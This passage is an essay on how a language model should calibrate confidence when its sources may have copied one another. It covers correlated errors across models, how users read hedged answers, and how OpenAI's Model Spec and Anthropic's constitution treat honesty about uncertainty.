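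A model should therefore lower its confidence only when it has evidence that its sources copied one another. An accusation of copying isn't evidence if the accuser would make it against any consensus they disliked, because they would be just as likely to make it if the sources were independent. Shared mistakes and citation trails are evidence, but they can take a lot of work to find. Greenberg had to go through 242 papers to show how few data sets supported the claim about muscle disease.

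Requiring proof of copying for every claim would be too strict. If a developer samples claims about small-town bridges and finds that most have only one original source, that is a good reason to be cautious about the next such claim, even if nobody has investigated its sources. The developer would need a separate sample to justify caution about climate science.

Even an accuser who proved that a consensus rested on copying would still need evidence for a rival theory.

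**A model's judgment of whether its sources copied one another comes from the same corpus.** A model that learned the bridge's date from copied pages may also have learned from them that "historians have confirmed" it. The papers on muscle disease presented their claim as established, so a model trained on them might rate the field as well supported.

This objection is largely right for a model that answers from its weights alone. General knowledge about local history could justify some caution about bridges as a group, but it wouldn't identify the bridges with several good sources.

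Asking other models adds less information than their number suggests. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes a study by Kohli in which nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Because their errors were correlated, the nine judgments contained about as much information as two independent votes. The figure is specific to those models and that task, but it is a reason to base any discount in confidence on evidence from outside the models, such as by tracing the training documents or checking the archives.

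**Users may misread a hedge or ignore it.** If an answer includes a note that the date of 1911 "rests on a single source", some users may take it to mean that the date is wrong. Others may skip the note, especially if the model adds one to every answer.

Careful wording could reduce the first problem. A model could say that it is about 70% sure the bridge opened in 1911, that the accounts all seem to come from one newspaper column, and that it knows of no evidence for another year. The last point makes clear that the model isn't disagreeing with the column. To reduce the second problem, a model could mention thin support only when it noticeably changes the model's confidence or when the user is about to rely on the answer.

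This reply is weaker than the others because it depends on how people read such sentences. Researchers could test this by showing different groups the number alone, the warning alone, or both, then asking how likely 1911 is to be correct. If the warning pushed people's estimates below 70%, it would be making them discount too much.

### What developers ask of their models

In their published guidelines for model behavior, OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for honesty about uncertainty. This would cover an answer with thin support if the model could detect that the support was thin.

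The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 29 October 2026, is organized around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An earlier revision in August clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

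In its April 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from factual errors. But a model that has counted a thousand copies of one source as a thousand independent sources will be almost certain when it shouldn't be, and reporting its confidence truthfully won't correct that.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the October version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Ten articles that may or may not share a source would make a more useful example.

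In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. Claude should not convey more or less confidence than it has, and it should disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Anthropic describes the constitution as the final authority on its vision for Claude, but acknowledges that Claude's behavior may not always match it.

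These instructions support lowering confidence when there is evidence of copying, even if an official body has repeated the copied claim. They also offer some protection against using lower confidence as an excuse for vagueness, because the constitution treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate people, as a breach of honesty. Under the constitution, Claude is also meant to volunteer information that a user would probably want, which could include the fact that a date comes from a single column.

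The constitution's honesty section does not mention whether sources are independent. Elsewhere, Anthropic says it may issue more specific guidelines, and one of its examples is how to weight search results that differ in reliability. A guideline that rated each page separately would not prevent double counting, because ten copies of a reliable report would each get a good rating. It would also need to include a rule for counting pages that share a source.
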